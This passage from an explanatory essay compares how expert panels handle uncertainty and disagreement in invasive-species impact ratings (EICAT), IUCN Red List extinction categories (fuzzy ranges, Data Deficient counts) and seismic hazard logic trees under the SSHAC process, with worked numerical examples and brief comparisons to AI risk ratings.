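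The problem also affects protocols other than EICAT. *Consistency of impact assessment protocols for non-native species* (2019), by González-Moreno, Lazzaro and colleagues, reports 2,614 assessments in which 89 specialists scored 57 species using 11 protocols. It measures disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. The coefficient averaged 40% and reached 223%. For a species with an average score of 3, a coefficient of 40% would mean a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

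Scores varied less when the assessors knew the species well, when the rules required a lot of expertise, and when the scale had fewer levels. The effect of fewer levels may be partly an artefact, since a short scale leaves less room to differ. The coefficient also treats ordinal scores as quantities. Adding one to every score would reduce it without changing anyone's judgement, so the 40% is only a rough guide to how much the specialists disagreed.

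Discussion had a large effect in a smaller study by Turbé, Strubbe and colleagues, *Assessing the assessments* (2017). Sixteen experts met for two days and used four sets of rules, including EICAT, to assess two parrots that have spread in Europe, the ring-necked parakeet and the monk parakeet. They worked alone on the first day. On the second, they discussed the ring-necked parakeet with a facilitator and voted anonymously on each question, up to three times, until two-thirds agreed. They had time to do this for only two of the four sets of rules, neither of them EICAT.

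The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 when everyone agrees. After the experts discussed their scores, agreement on how much harm the parakeet did rose from 0.42 to 0.84 with one set of rules and from 0.44 to 0.79 with the other. Agreement on the confidence ratings stayed low, rising from 0.04 to 0.27 and from 0.09 to 0.30.

A group can agree on the wrong answer. Vernet and colleagues warn that seeking consensus may encourage groupthink and reward overconfident people. Anonymous voting should reduce that danger, but neither parrot had a known correct score to check the result against.

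These studies also give reasons to distrust the confidence labels. Clarke and colleagues found no correlation in either round between the assessors' average confidence in a species and how far apart their ratings were, so a high label did not indicate that a second assessor would agree. Turbé and colleagues found that experts were generally confident about both parrots, even though there was much less evidence about one of them, the monk parakeet.

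### What happens to a dissenting view

If a species' assessors cannot agree, IUCN's guidelines let the majority decide. At least one reviewer who took no part in the assessment then checks the assessment. After publication, anyone can challenge the result on scientific or technical grounds. The challenger and the assessor must first work out whether they are using the same data, and whether they disagree about the facts or about how to interpret them and apply the criteria.

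If they still cannot agree, three members of the body that oversees EICAT decide. IUCN publishes the reasons but not the deliberations. The confidence label describes only the evidence, so a level that passed by a narrow majority could look the same as one that every assessor supported.

### Should the worst report decide?

It makes sense to classify a species by its worst recorded impact. Blackburn and colleagues wanted to flag species that could do serious damage, so that people would examine such species closely before or soon after they arrived somewhere new. An average would hide a local extinction among many reports of minor harm. The maximum also depends only on the order of the levels, so unlike an average, it is valid on an ordinal scale.

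Turbé and colleagues found that the four sets of rules often gave different results when they averaged each parrot's scores, but mostly consistent results when they used its worst score. However, the worst scores bunched near the top of the scale, which made it harder to tell species apart. They recommend using the worst score for new arrivals, where missing a dangerous species could have very serious consequences, and the average for widespread species, where control is expensive and a finer ranking would help.

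Probert and colleagues object that ranking species by the maximum rule loses information about doubt. Assessors rate their confidence in each report, and the species inherits one of those confidence labels. The label does not show whether the species' level rests on one report or 50. It also does not reflect the possibility that worse harm went unreported, which IUCN's guidelines explicitly leave out.

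As a result, a well-studied species will tend to score higher than an equally harmful one that few people have studied. Suppose an alien species causes local extinctions in 10% of the places it invades, and each study covers one place at random. Three studies have a 27% chance of finding an extinction, and thirty have a 96% chance. Researchers study invaders more in richer regions, partly because of money. Most of the amphibians, birds and bamboos that researchers have assessed are Data Deficient.

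Mistakes can also raise the score of a well-studied species. If each report has an independent 5% chance of getting too high a level, there is a 14% chance of at least one such mistake among three reports and a 79% chance among thirty. Under the maximum rule, one mistake may be enough to raise the species' level. Reviewers will catch some of these mistakes, but more research makes an inflated score more likely unless someone checks the reports that set the level.

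Researchers disagree about what to do when a species' impact level is high but confidence in it is low. Probert and colleagues think that, other things being equal, the best candidates for action are species with high impact and high confidence. Turbé and colleagues think low confidence can itself be a reason to act, as a precaution. Strubbe and co-authors (2019) argue that precaution belongs in the later decision about managing a species, not in the assessment of its impact. EICAT builds precaution into the assessment by scoring a species on its worst reported impact and by attributing impacts to the alien species when the cause is unclear, so a manager who then adds more precaution may be counting the same doubt twice.

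IUCN's 2020 guidelines kept the maximum rule but require assessors to consider whether a study lasted long enough to give an accurate picture. According to Probert and colleagues, earlier guidance treated the length of a study as unimportant because only the highest impact counted. IUCN recommends reassessing each species at least every five years, and a species' level can fall if new evidence shows that it was set too high. For example, researchers might discover that an alien plant had merely spread into land that native plants were already losing for other reasons. Eradicating a species does not lower its level, because the level records the worst harm the species has done.

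## How does the Red List treat a species that could fall in several categories?

IUCN's older scheme, the Red List of Threatened Species, has a way to record whether the true level is more likely to be higher or lower, which the confidence label on an EICAT rating does not show. Assessors who can't count a population exactly can enter a range, work out every category consistent with that range, and then choose one. IUCN publishes the chosen category as the listing and asks assessors to put the full range of possible categories in the supporting documents.

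### The categories and the five criteria

The Red List ranks species by extinction risk, from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered to Extinct in the Wild and Extinct (IUCN 2024, guidelines version 16). Two further categories, Data Deficient and Not Evaluated, are outside the ranking. A species counts as threatened if it is Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. By 2025, assessors had covered 172,620 species and found 48,646 of them threatened, as Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026) report in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*.

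A species can qualify as threatened under any of five criteria. The table gives their main thresholds. "Mature" animals or plants are those that can reproduce.

| Criterion | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Population decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| B. Small geographic range | Under 20,000 km² | Under 5,000 km² | Under 100 km² |
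| C. Small and declining population | Under 10,000 mature | Under 2,500 mature | Under 250 mature |
| D. Very small population | Under 1,000 mature | Under 250 mature | Under 50 mature |
| E. Calculated chance of extinction | 10% in 100 years | 20% in 20 years or five generations | 50% in ten years or three generations |

The Red List gives a species the highest category that any criterion supports. IUCN compares this to emergency doctors, who treat a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging it with the healthy signs. Some criteria have extra conditions. To qualify under criterion B, for example, a species must have a small range and meet two of three other conditions, such as a continuing decline.

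IUCN accepts that the thresholds are subjective, because they divide a continuous risk into categories. It chose them partly for practical reasons. For example, it raised the lowest threshold for population decline from 20% to 30% because smaller declines were hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations.

### Carrying a range through the rules

The criteria were easy to apply to exact numbers, but assessors rarely had any, and at first there was no specific guidance on what to do without them. Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues (2000), in *Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty*, proposed a method that leaves the criteria and thresholds unchanged. IUCN has included it in the guidelines since 2001. It has four steps:

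1. For each uncertain quantity, give the lowest and highest plausible values, and a best estimate if there is one.
2. Use these ranges, instead of single numbers, in every calculation.
3. Compare the resulting ranges with the thresholds, and note every category they leave open.
4. Choose one category for the listing.

Suppose surveys suggest that a species has 2 to 4 animals per square kilometre over 100 to 150 square kilometres, and that 50% to 60% of the animals are mature. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 100 mature animals, and multiplying the three highest gives 360. Under criterion D, the species could be Endangered or Vulnerable. An assessor who used only the middle of each range would get 206 mature animals and list the species as Endangered, without showing that it could also be Vulnerable.

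The range of 100 to 360 is cautious in that it allows for all three estimates being wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. The range may be realistic if the errors have a common cause, such as a survey team that visited only the best habitat.

A range of estimates can also narrow the possible categories. IUCN gives the example of a species with ten-year generations and an estimated extinction risk of 20–60% over 100 years, 10–30% over 50 years and 5–10% over 30 years. The species is at least Vulnerable under criterion E, because even the lowest 100-year figure exceeds 10%. It cannot be Critically Endangered under that criterion, because the 30-year risk is far below the 50% threshold. The 50-year range includes the 20% threshold for Endangered, so the assessor records "Vulnerable to Endangered" and lists the species under one of them.

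A species' possible categories can skip one. A species might have a range small enough for Endangered and clearly meet one of the extra conditions in criterion B, while nobody knows whether it meets a second. It is Endangered if it does, but may be only Near Threatened if it doesn't. IUCN tells assessors to record the whole span and choose the most plausible category, and allows them to choose Vulnerable, the category in between. A plausible range that lists only adjacent tiers would hide that the answer depends on a single yes-or-no question.

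### What a fuzzy number is

The method represents each uncertain quantity as a fuzzy number, which describes how possible each value is on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest kind is a triangle. Possibility is 0 at the lowest plausible value, rises in a straight line to 1 at the best estimate, and falls back to 0 at the highest plausible value. If the best estimate is a range, the shape has a flat top.

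Suppose the lowest plausible population is 180, the best estimate is 400 and the highest plausible value is 1,100. Cutting the triangle formed by these values halfway up gives a narrower range, 290 to 750. A computer can do the same arithmetic on the ranges at many heights and combine the results into a new fuzzy number.

In this example, Endangered has a possibility of about 0.32, the greatest possibility of any population below 250. Vulnerable has a possibility of 1 because it contains the best estimate, and a population of 1,000 or more has a possibility of about 0.14. These figures add up to 1.46, so they cannot be probabilities. They rank the categories by how well each fits the estimate, but do not measure how often each would be right.

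The method treats only the inputs as fuzzy and keeps the thresholds sharp, so a population of 249 counts as Endangered under criterion D and one of 250 does not. It therefore deals mainly with epistemic uncertainty. It can't fix vague wording in the criteria, which has to be rewritten. For example, one part of criterion D makes a species Vulnerable if it occupies "typically" less than 20 square kilometres and faces a plausible threat that could quickly push it to the edge of extinction. IUCN complains that people often treat the 20 as a strict limit, when it was meant as an example. Critics have called this rule both too broad and too narrow.

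### Dispute tolerance and risk tolerance

The method has two settings, each running from 0 to 1. Dispute tolerance sets how much of the spread between experts' estimates the assessor keeps. At 0, the assessor keeps every value that any expert thinks plausible, and at 1, only the values that all of them accept. Risk tolerance determines where in the remaining range the listing falls. At a low, precautionary setting, the species counts as threatened unless it very probably isn't, and at a high, evidentiary setting, only if there is strong evidence that it is.

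Suppose three experts estimate how many mature animals are left of an imaginary species, and only criterion D applies.

| Estimate | Mature animals | Categories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 180 to 300 | Endangered, Vulnerable |
| Expert 2 | 200 to 600 | Endangered, Vulnerable |
| Expert 3 | 240 to 1,100 | Endangered, Vulnerable, Near Threatened |
| Full spread (dispute tolerance 0) | 180 to 1,100 | Endangered, Vulnerable, Near Threatened |
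| Overlap (dispute tolerance 1) | 240 to 300 | Endangered, Vulnerable |

A population of 1,100, the top of the full range of estimates, counts as Near Threatened rather than Least Concern because it is close to the threshold for Vulnerable. Everyone agrees that the species is not Critically Endangered, since nobody puts the population below 50.

Risk tolerance can be pictured as a position along the range, with 0 at the low end and 1 at the high end. At 0.4, for example, the full spread gives 180 + 0.4 × 920, or 548 animals. This is a simplification, because the full method also uses best estimates and the shapes of the fuzzy numbers, but it shows what the setting does:

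| Risk tolerance | Listing from the full spread | Listing from the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Endangered (180) | Endangered (240) |
| 0.4 | Vulnerable (548) | Vulnerable (264) |
| 0.5 | Vulnerable (640) | Vulnerable (270) |
| 1 | Near Threatened (1,100) | Vulnerable (300) |

The species is Vulnerable at any setting from about 0.08 to 0.89 with the full spread, and at any setting above about 0.17 with the overlap. The experts' disagreement about whose range to keep therefore doesn't change the listing at settings from about 0.17 to 0.89, which include the whole middle of the scale. It matters only between about 0.08 and 0.17, where the full spread gives Vulnerable and the overlap gives Endangered, and above about 0.89, where the full spread gives Near Threatened and the overlap gives Vulnerable.

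A high dispute tolerance can make an estimate look precise when the experts disagree. The overlap is only 60 animals wide, half as wide as the narrowest range any expert gave, because the experts disagree. If the third expert had said 400 to 1,100, there would have been no overlap. IUCN recommends setting dispute tolerance low, in most cases to 0, so that the assessment reflects the real extent of the uncertainty. It says there can be reason to drop extreme values that are unrealistic, such as those that reflect an expert's bias.

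### "Precautionary but realistic"

IUCN tells assessors to resist an evidentiary attitude and be "precautionary but realistic". It suggests a risk tolerance slightly below the middle, "perhaps" between 0.40 and 0.49. It also warns against reasoning from the worst case, which would put too many species in high categories. A risk tolerance of 0 would work much like the rule-out standard in AI, and IUCN's recommended setting is much less strict.

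The guidelines also contain a stricter rule for cases where two or more threatened categories remain plausible after the assessor has removed extreme or unlikely values. The precautionary approach is then to list the species in the highest of those categories. The overlap of 240 to 300 leaves both Endangered and Vulnerable open, so this rule gives Endangered, while a risk tolerance of 0.40 to 0.49 gives Vulnerable. An assessor could reconcile the two results by treating 240 to 249 as an unlikely extreme, but another could reasonably keep those values. IUCN's requirement to document the choice matters because two careful assessors could follow the same guidelines and publish different categories.

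A different rule applies when a species could plausibly fall anywhere from Least Concern to Vulnerable or Endangered. The assessor can then choose Near Threatened, unless the best estimate is in a threatened category. Near Threatened can therefore describe a species known to be just short of Vulnerable, or one that could be either safe or threatened.

IUCN wants a single risk tolerance for the whole global list, regardless of how important a species is or how much it would cost to save, since those considerations belong in later decisions about what to protect. National lists can use a different tolerance, because the right level of caution depends on the values of whoever makes the list. The global Red List only measures risk, and IUCN warns against using it alone to set priorities. A regulator that attaches duties to a category has more reason than IUCN to consider the consequences of misclassification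 when choosing its tolerance.

According to *Using fuzzy intervals to represent measurement error and scientific uncertainty* (1999), a paper on the same approach, choosing a single category reveals the analyst's attitude to evidence, but is not required and "may be counterproductive". IUCN requires it anyway. It concedes that the listing itself doesn't show the level of doubt, so anyone who wants to know whether "Vulnerable" was a close call has to read the documentation.

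### When a species changes category

IUCN moves a species to a higher category without delay, but normally moves it to a lower one only after it has failed to meet the higher category's criteria for five years. The delay adds some caution and should keep a species near a threshold from changing category with every new count. It does not apply if the original listing was a mistake.

Assessors must also record why the category changed. In two of IUCN's examples, a species listed as Endangered with an estimated 150 mature animals moves to Vulnerable when the estimate rises to 400. In the first, the known population grew to 350 and surveyors found another 50 animals. The growth alone took the species past 250, the threshold for Vulnerable, so the improvement is genuine. In the second, the known population grew only to 200, and surveyors found 200 animals that had been there all along. The species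 should have been listed as Vulnerable originally, so the assessor records the reason as new information.

Assessors must also record a change in their attitude to risk, under the code "other". A similar code would have made Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 easier to interpret.

### When the answer can be "Data Deficient"

An assessor can list a species as Data Deficient when there isn't enough information to judge, directly or indirectly, its risk of extinction. The species may be well studied in other ways. Scientists might know what a frog eats and how it breeds but not how many there are or where else it lives.

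IUCN tells assessors to use the Data Deficient category only when there is "really no alternative", because species in it are less obvious targets for conservation even if their needs are great. A species qualifies if every category from Least Concern to Critically Endangered is equally plausible, but not if assessors are only unsure between two or three. If they can rule out one end of the scale, they should normally choose from the remaining categories.

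IUCN's guidance on species that people have found in only one place shows how little evidence may be enough:

- If there is no information about its current status or possible threats, it is Data Deficient.
- If the area is fairly well known and has no plausible threats, it is Least Concern, unless it meets another criterion.
- If people have searched there and in a reasonable number of other places, and estimate that no more than 50 mature individuals survive, it is Critically Endangered.
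- If searches have failed to find it since the first specimen and the area has threats, it may be Extinct, or Critically Endangered with a "Possibly Extinct" tag.

IUCN also describes a rare bird known from two specimens collected in 1851, one sighting in 1905 and a report of three birds in 1972. Scientists know almost nothing about it. But the lack of sightings counts as evidence that it is rare, only because birdwatchers visit the places where it may survive and would probably have seen it if it were common. IUCN therefore considers it safe to assume that there are fewer than 50 mature birds, which makes the species Critically Endangered.

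NatureServe, a conservation research organisation, reports that 14% of assessed species are Data Deficient. That share has been falling for about a decade, which Akçakaya and colleagues attribute to better data and clearer guidance. NatureServe worked with Cazalis, Hoffman and colleagues, whose 2023 paper, *Prioritizing the reassessment of data deficient species on the IUCN Red List*, presents a way to find Data Deficient species that could now get a proper category.

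### Counting species that nobody could classify

Data Deficient species make it harder to say what share of a group is threatened. IUCN's solution is to publish three figures, based on different assumptions. Take an imaginary group of 1,000 living species, of which 200 are threatened and 150 are Data Deficient:

- **Lower figure:** none of the Data Deficient species is threatened, so the share is 200/1,000, or 20%.
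- **Middle figure:** Data Deficient species are threatened as often as the rest, so the share is 200/850, or about 24%.
- **Upper figure:** all of the Data Deficient species are threatened, so the share is 350/1,000, or 35%.

In its report on the Red List for 2017 to 2020, IUCN calls the middle figure the best estimate. If the other species are in the right categories, the lower and upper figures are firm limits on the effect of the missing data. The middle figure depends on an assumption that could easily be wrong. Some species may be hard to find because few are left, and then the true share would be above 24%.

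None of these figures corrects for species that nobody has assessed. About 28% of species on the whole Red List are threatened, but assessors have covered only around 7% of described species, and those are not a random sample. According to NECCA's *IUCN Red List*, a Greek government page, IUCN therefore cannot estimate the threatened share of all species.

### Fuzzy numbers or probabilities?

Some researchers have tried to give each category a probability instead of listing a range of categories. They use Bayesian methods, which start with a probability for each category and update it as evidence comes in.

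In 2010 Newton proposed classifying species with a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram of linked quantities, such as population size and rate of decline, in which each quantity has a table showing how its probabilities depend on the others. After an assessor enters the evidence, the network calculates a probability for each category. Newton compared the results with those of the fuzzy method. Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues, who invented the fuzzy method, replied in 2012 and identified three types of difference between the results. The most important was that the two methods put some species with uncertain data in different categories.

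The commentary, *IUCN classifications under uncertainty*, defends the fuzzy results as consistent with IUCN's criteria and guidelines. That consistency is a fair reason to use them for official listings. It is weaker evidence that fuzzy numbers describe uncertainty better, because IUCN had adopted the fuzzy method in its guidelines in 2001, so the results were almost bound to be consistent with them. It also doesn't show which method better identifies the species that will go extinct.

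Their other objection is stronger. They accept that Bayesian networks may have merit, but want an "explicit and objective method" for turning uncertain data into probabilities. The earlier estimate, with a low of 180, a best estimate of 400 and a high of 1,100, shows why. The chance that the species is Endangered is about 2% if an analyst treats the triangle as a probability distribution, but about 8% if the analyst ignores the best estimate and treats every value in the range as equally likely. The assessor never said which distribution was right, and may have no basis for choosing.

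But fuzzy numbers also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide where the range ends. *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020), a post on Akçakaya's work, acknowledges that the guidelines need much more specific advice on how to do this. Almost no species has enough data to calculate a 90% or 95% interval, though academics may debate which to use. A wider range can make another category possible, just as a different probability table can.

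Probabilities are easier to defend when there is plenty of data. *Quantifying Conservation Concern* describes a Bayesian analysis of the lapwing, a wading bird that people in Britain have monitored closely. The analysis combines maps of the birds' territories with survival records from ringed birds to estimate the probability that the species belongs in each category. For a beetle that has hardly ever been seen, an analyst would have to invent most of the inputs, so it would be more honest to give a wide range.

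### Would another assessor choose the same category?

The fuzzy method shows how uncertain an assessor is, but two assessors can still interpret the same evidence differently. Regan, Burgman and colleagues (2005), in *The Consistency of Extinction Risk Classification Protocols*, gave 18 assessors identical information about 13 species. The assessors estimated the quantities needed for three classification systems, including IUCN's. Under all three systems, the ratings for several species ranged from low to high risk depending on the assessor.

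Assessors tended to agree about which species belonged in the highest and lowest categories, but agreed poorly about the ones in between. They all had the same information, so better literature searches could not have reduced the disagreement, whereas they might have for the insects in the EICAT study. Regan and colleagues recommend training manuals, peer review, consensus among several assessors, and formal methods for carrying uncertainty through the calculations. Three of them had helped devise the fuzzy method, so they were not neutral about the last recommendation. Still, the disagreement they found is a good reason to distrust a category chosen by only one person.

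The criteria seem to do better at separating species in serious danger from the rest. Akçakaya and colleagues describe a test by Keith and co-authors that used pairs of related species, one now extinct and the other still alive. Using data collected before the extinctions, assessors correctly put the extinct species in high-risk categories and the survivors in low-risk ones, but their results varied a lot because they interpreted the same evidence differently. Tests like this have to use old cases or computer simulations because listing a living species may prompt people to save it, and its survival then doesn't show that the listing was wrong.

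It is also unclear how often assessors have used the fuzzy method. IUCN's database includes a module that does the calculations, but in 2020 it was still optional, and Akçakaya was trying to make it compulsory. According to *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species*, some assessors "would rather not think about uncertainty at all". The ranges assessors gave for a related calculation, of the chance that a species was already extinct, seemed narrower than was prudent.

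## How does earthquake hazard analysis keep rival expert models?

Engineers who design nuclear plants and dams need earthquake probabilities, but experts often disagree about the underlying science. Analysts therefore repeat the calculation with each defensible combination of models and give each combination a weight. They can then report the spread of answers as well as the average. Red List assessors, by contrast, choose one category from those consistent with the evidence.

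### The yearly chance of strong shaking

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength in a year. It produces a hazard curve, which shows that chance for a range of strengths. Drawing the curve from observation alone would take thousands of years (Baker, 2019), so analysts calculate it from two inputs. The first describes where earthquakes happen, how often, and how large they are, and the second describes how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size.

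For each type of earthquake, the analyst multiplies its yearly rate by the chance that one such earthquake would exceed the chosen strength at the site, then adds up the results:

yearly chance of exceedance ≈ sum of (yearly rate × chance that one such earthquake exceeds the strength)

Suppose a fault produces a magnitude 6 earthquake about once in 100 years and a magnitude 7 about once in 1,000. If 1% of the smaller earthquakes and 10% of the larger ones would cause shaking above the chosen strength, the yearly chance of such shaking is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or once in 5,000 years on average.

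The 1% and 10% reflect natural randomness, which seismologists call aleatory variability. Two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a site differently, and the model includes that variation. But the analyst may also doubt the model, such as whether the fault can produce a magnitude 8 or whether the 10% should be 30%. This is epistemic uncertainty, and analysts calculate a separate curve for each alternative to account for it.

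The line between the two is partly a matter of choice. For example, if a model ignores soil type, the extra shaking on soft ground looks random, but a more detailed model would explain it. In the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, a review panel accepted that the distinction helps analysts question experts and decide what research to do. But the panel found it sometimes ambiguous and doubted how much it helped the people who use the final results.

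### A logic tree with four branches

A logic tree is a diagram with a fork for each disputed question and a weight on each answer. A path through the tree picks one answer at every fork, and multiplying the weights along the path gives the weight of that combination.

Imagine that experts disagree about two things. They give a weight of 0.6 to the view that the largest possible earthquake on a fault is magnitude 7, and 0.4 to magnitude 8. They are evenly split on whether shaking fades quickly or slowly with distance. There are four branches:

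| Branch | Largest earthquake | Shaking fades | Weight | Yearly chance of exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Magnitude 7 | Quickly | 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | Magnitude 7 | Slowly | 0.3 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | Magnitude 8 | Quickly | 0.2 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | Magnitude 8 | Slowly | 0.2 | 0.0030 |

The mean is the sum of each chance times its weight:

0.00006 + 0.00012 + 0.00020 + 0.00060 = 0.00098

The median is the estimate at which the weights, added up from the lowest estimate, first reach at least half the total. The running sum is 0.3 after branch 1 and 0.6 after branch 2, so the median is branch 2's estimate, 0.0004. Shaking this strong comes about once in 1,000 years by the mean and once in 2,500 years by the median.

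Branch 4 has only a fifth of the weight but supplies 61% of the mean, because its estimate is 15 times as high as branch 1's. Doubling branch 4's estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0060 would raise the mean to 0.00158 but leave the median at 0.0004, because the median depends only on which estimates are above and below it, not on how far away they are.

There is a good argument for using the mean in safety decisions. If the weights are genuine probabilities, the mean is the overall chance of exceedance next year, given the experts' knowledge and uncertainty. It also responds to a minority view that would be disastrous if true. But the mean alone, 0.00098, doesn't show whether the experts roughly agreed on that figure or most thought it far too high. Here, 60% of the weight is on estimates less than half the mean.

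Reporting percentiles fixes this. The 16th percentile in the example is 0.0002 and the 84th is 0.0030, so the defensible estimates differ by a factor of 15. Percentiles do not show why the estimates differ, so analysts also calculate how much each fork affects the estimate. The average is 0.0003 across the magnitude 7 branches and 0.0020 across the magnitude 8 branches, nearly seven times as high. Changing from quick to slow fading raises the average less than threefold. Research on the fault would therefore probably narrow the range more than research on how shaking fades.

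Caltrans, California's transport department, suggests that reducing epistemic uncertainty in the national hazard model could lower hazard estimates and make bridges cheaper. In the example, ruling out branch 4 would cut the mean by about half, to 0.000475, while confirming it would triple the mean. If 0.2 is the right probability for branch 4, these outcomes average out to the current mean of 0.00098, so nobody should expect research to lower the yearly chance unless the high branches now have too much weight. The shaking strength engineers design for can still fall on average, because mixing rival curves makes extreme shaking look more likely than it does on a typical branch.

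### Two studies that disagreed

In the 1980s, two large American projects estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants. The Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the power industry, covered most of the same sites. Livermore questioned its experts individually, while the institute grouped its earthquake-source experts into teams and had its own analysts combine models of ground shaking.

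*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two projects' mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, but their medians were much closer. A few very high estimates in one of the studies could produce this pattern, as branch 4 does in the example. The discrepancy mattered for policy, and several follow-up studies did not fully explain it.

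The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute responded by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Its seven members, who wrote the 1997 report, concluded that differences between studies came mostly from how they gathered and combined expert opinion, rather than from the earth science. They decided not to work out which study was right. The National Academies panel reviewing the report had asked them to document how they drew their lessons from earlier studies, and complained that they did not provide the details. Their conclusion is plausible, but readers cannot fully check it.

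### What the experts have to agree on

A committee that votes on the best model throws away the losing models. SSHAC wanted experts to agree on how to represent their disagreement. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, a summary of the project, distinguish four kinds of consensus:

1. Every expert believes in the same model or the same value.
2. Every expert believes in the same probability distribution.
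3. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents them as a group.
4. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents the whole scientific community.

The SSHAC process aims for the fourth kind of consensus, which the committee thought might be the easiest to reach. An expert who is sure that the fault cannot produce a magnitude 8 earthquake may still accept 40% as a fair weight for the opposite view.

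The committee found outliers hard to handle. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the damage scale, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, that view would get 20% of the weight. The committee suggested asking the panel what share of their colleagues would agree and weighting the view by that share, so if the panel said one in a hundred, the view would get 1%.

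Suppose four experts put the yearly chance at 0.0004 and one outlier puts it at 0.01. With equal weights, the mean is 0.0023. If the outlier gets only 1% of the weight, the mean falls to about 0.0005, but the outlier still accounts for a fifth of it.

In its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the NRC now tells experts to leave out any interpretation they consider indefensible instead of giving it a token weight. They must explain each exclusion in writing. This stops a bad model from distorting the mean, but it makes exclusion decisions much more important, because a minority view that experts wrongly dismiss will not affect even the highest percentile.

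The NRC also changed the goal. SSHAC originally wanted to capture the views that the "informed technical community" would hold if every member had seen the study's data and joined its discussions. No such community exists, and the National Academies panel doubted that experts could speak for it on every issue. The 2018 goal is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. Experts now have to judge which interpretations are defensible instead of guessing what absent colleagues would think.

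### Evaluators, proponents and reviewers

SSHAC found that earlier studies had often confused experts about whether they were supposed to defend their own theories or judge everyone's. The process now gives people separate roles:

- **Proponents** argue for a particular model and answer challenges to it. They have no say in its weight.
- **Resource experts** present data impartially, including its limitations.
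- **Evaluators** compare all the models and data, build the logic tree and choose the weights. They take responsibility for the result.
- **Peer reviewers** follow the study from the start. They check that the evaluators considered the full range of models and justified their choices, whether or not the reviewers would have made the same ones.

An evaluator can temporarily act as a proponent, as long as everyone present knows about the switch. The NRC reports that evaluators who did this were willing to point out weaknesses in their own models, and sometimes recommended against using those models.

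The process has four levels, which need more people and more discussion as they go up:

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A team of about two | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team | Individual calls, meetings or emails |
| 3 | Usually five or more evaluators for each main topic, who agree on one logic tree | At least three workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, each with its own logic tree, which a facilitator combines | At least three workshops |

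All four levels require peer review by at least two people. At Level 3, the first workshop covers the important issues and the available data. At the second, proponents debate rival models. The evaluators then build a preliminary logic tree and see which parts of it affect the hazard most. At the third workshop, the reviewers question the evaluators about the tree. The evaluators then revise it, brief the reviewers and write up the study. Finally, the reviewers write a letter stating whether the evaluators followed the process and justified their judgements.

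At Level 4, the facilitator usually pools the experts' trees by giving them equal weight. Budnitz and colleagues argued that this is fair only if the experts are equally credible and well informed, and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. The workshops are partly meant to create these conditions by giving everyone the same data and arguments.

The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it asked the operators of American nuclear plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and by 2018 every plant had a Level 3 study to rely on.

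### Time and cost

*Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reports that Level 4 studies take three or four years. The study for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada took four years and used 25 evaluators. PEGASOS, a study of four Swiss nuclear plants, also took four years, with 21 evaluators. The first Level 3 study, of ground shaking in eastern North America, took four years as well, but organisers scheduled two years for a later one on earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States.

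The NRC compares the costs of the levels but gives no prices. Costs rise most from Level 2 to Level 3, because of the workshops, the travel and the larger number of people. The project manager alone needs to spend at least half of their working time on a Level 3 or 4 study. Some delays in these studies are avoidable. Hanks and colleagues describe short bursts of work separated by long gaps in which people forgot much of what they had learned, and recommend holding the workshops closer together.

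### Turning the curve into a design category

An engineer has to know which rules apply to a hospital or a block of flats, so for building codes the authorities reduce the family of hazard curves to a single strength of shaking and then to a category.

Choosing a single strength of shaking to design for requires first choosing a probability. A common choice was the shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years. The US Geological Survey's *What is earthquake hazard?* explains that this gave values close to those Californian engineers were already using in the 1970s. In the eastern United States, however, the values were too low to make buildings tough enough for a rare large earthquake, and about 5% in 50 years would have been more useful. The choice therefore reflected engineering judgement and existing practice as well as seismology. Current American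 codes use a more elaborate rule based on the risk of collapse, but still produce one design value for each site.

The choice between mean and median also affects how much shaking engineers design for. In the four-branch example, the chosen strength of shaking has about a 5% chance of being exceeded in 50 years by the mean and about 2% by the median. If engineers design for a 5% chance, they would build for roughly this strength using the mean and for weaker shaking using the median.

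The American standard for structural loads, ASCE 7, then sorts buildings into seismic design categories. For most buildings, the thresholds for short, sharp shaking are as follows, measured as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity (g):

| Design shaking | Category |
|---|---|
| Below 0.167 g | A |
| 0.167 g to just under 0.33 g | B |
| 0.33 g to just under 0.50 g | C |
| 0.50 g and above | D |

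A second set of thresholds covers slower shaking, and the stricter result usually applies. Categories E and F are for sites with the strongest slow shaking, typically close to major active faults. Hospitals and other essential buildings can get a stricter category than ordinary ones at the same site. With design shaking of 0.40 g, for instance, an ordinary office is in category C and a hospital in category D. The hazard estimate is the same for both, and the standard accounts for the consequences of failure separately.

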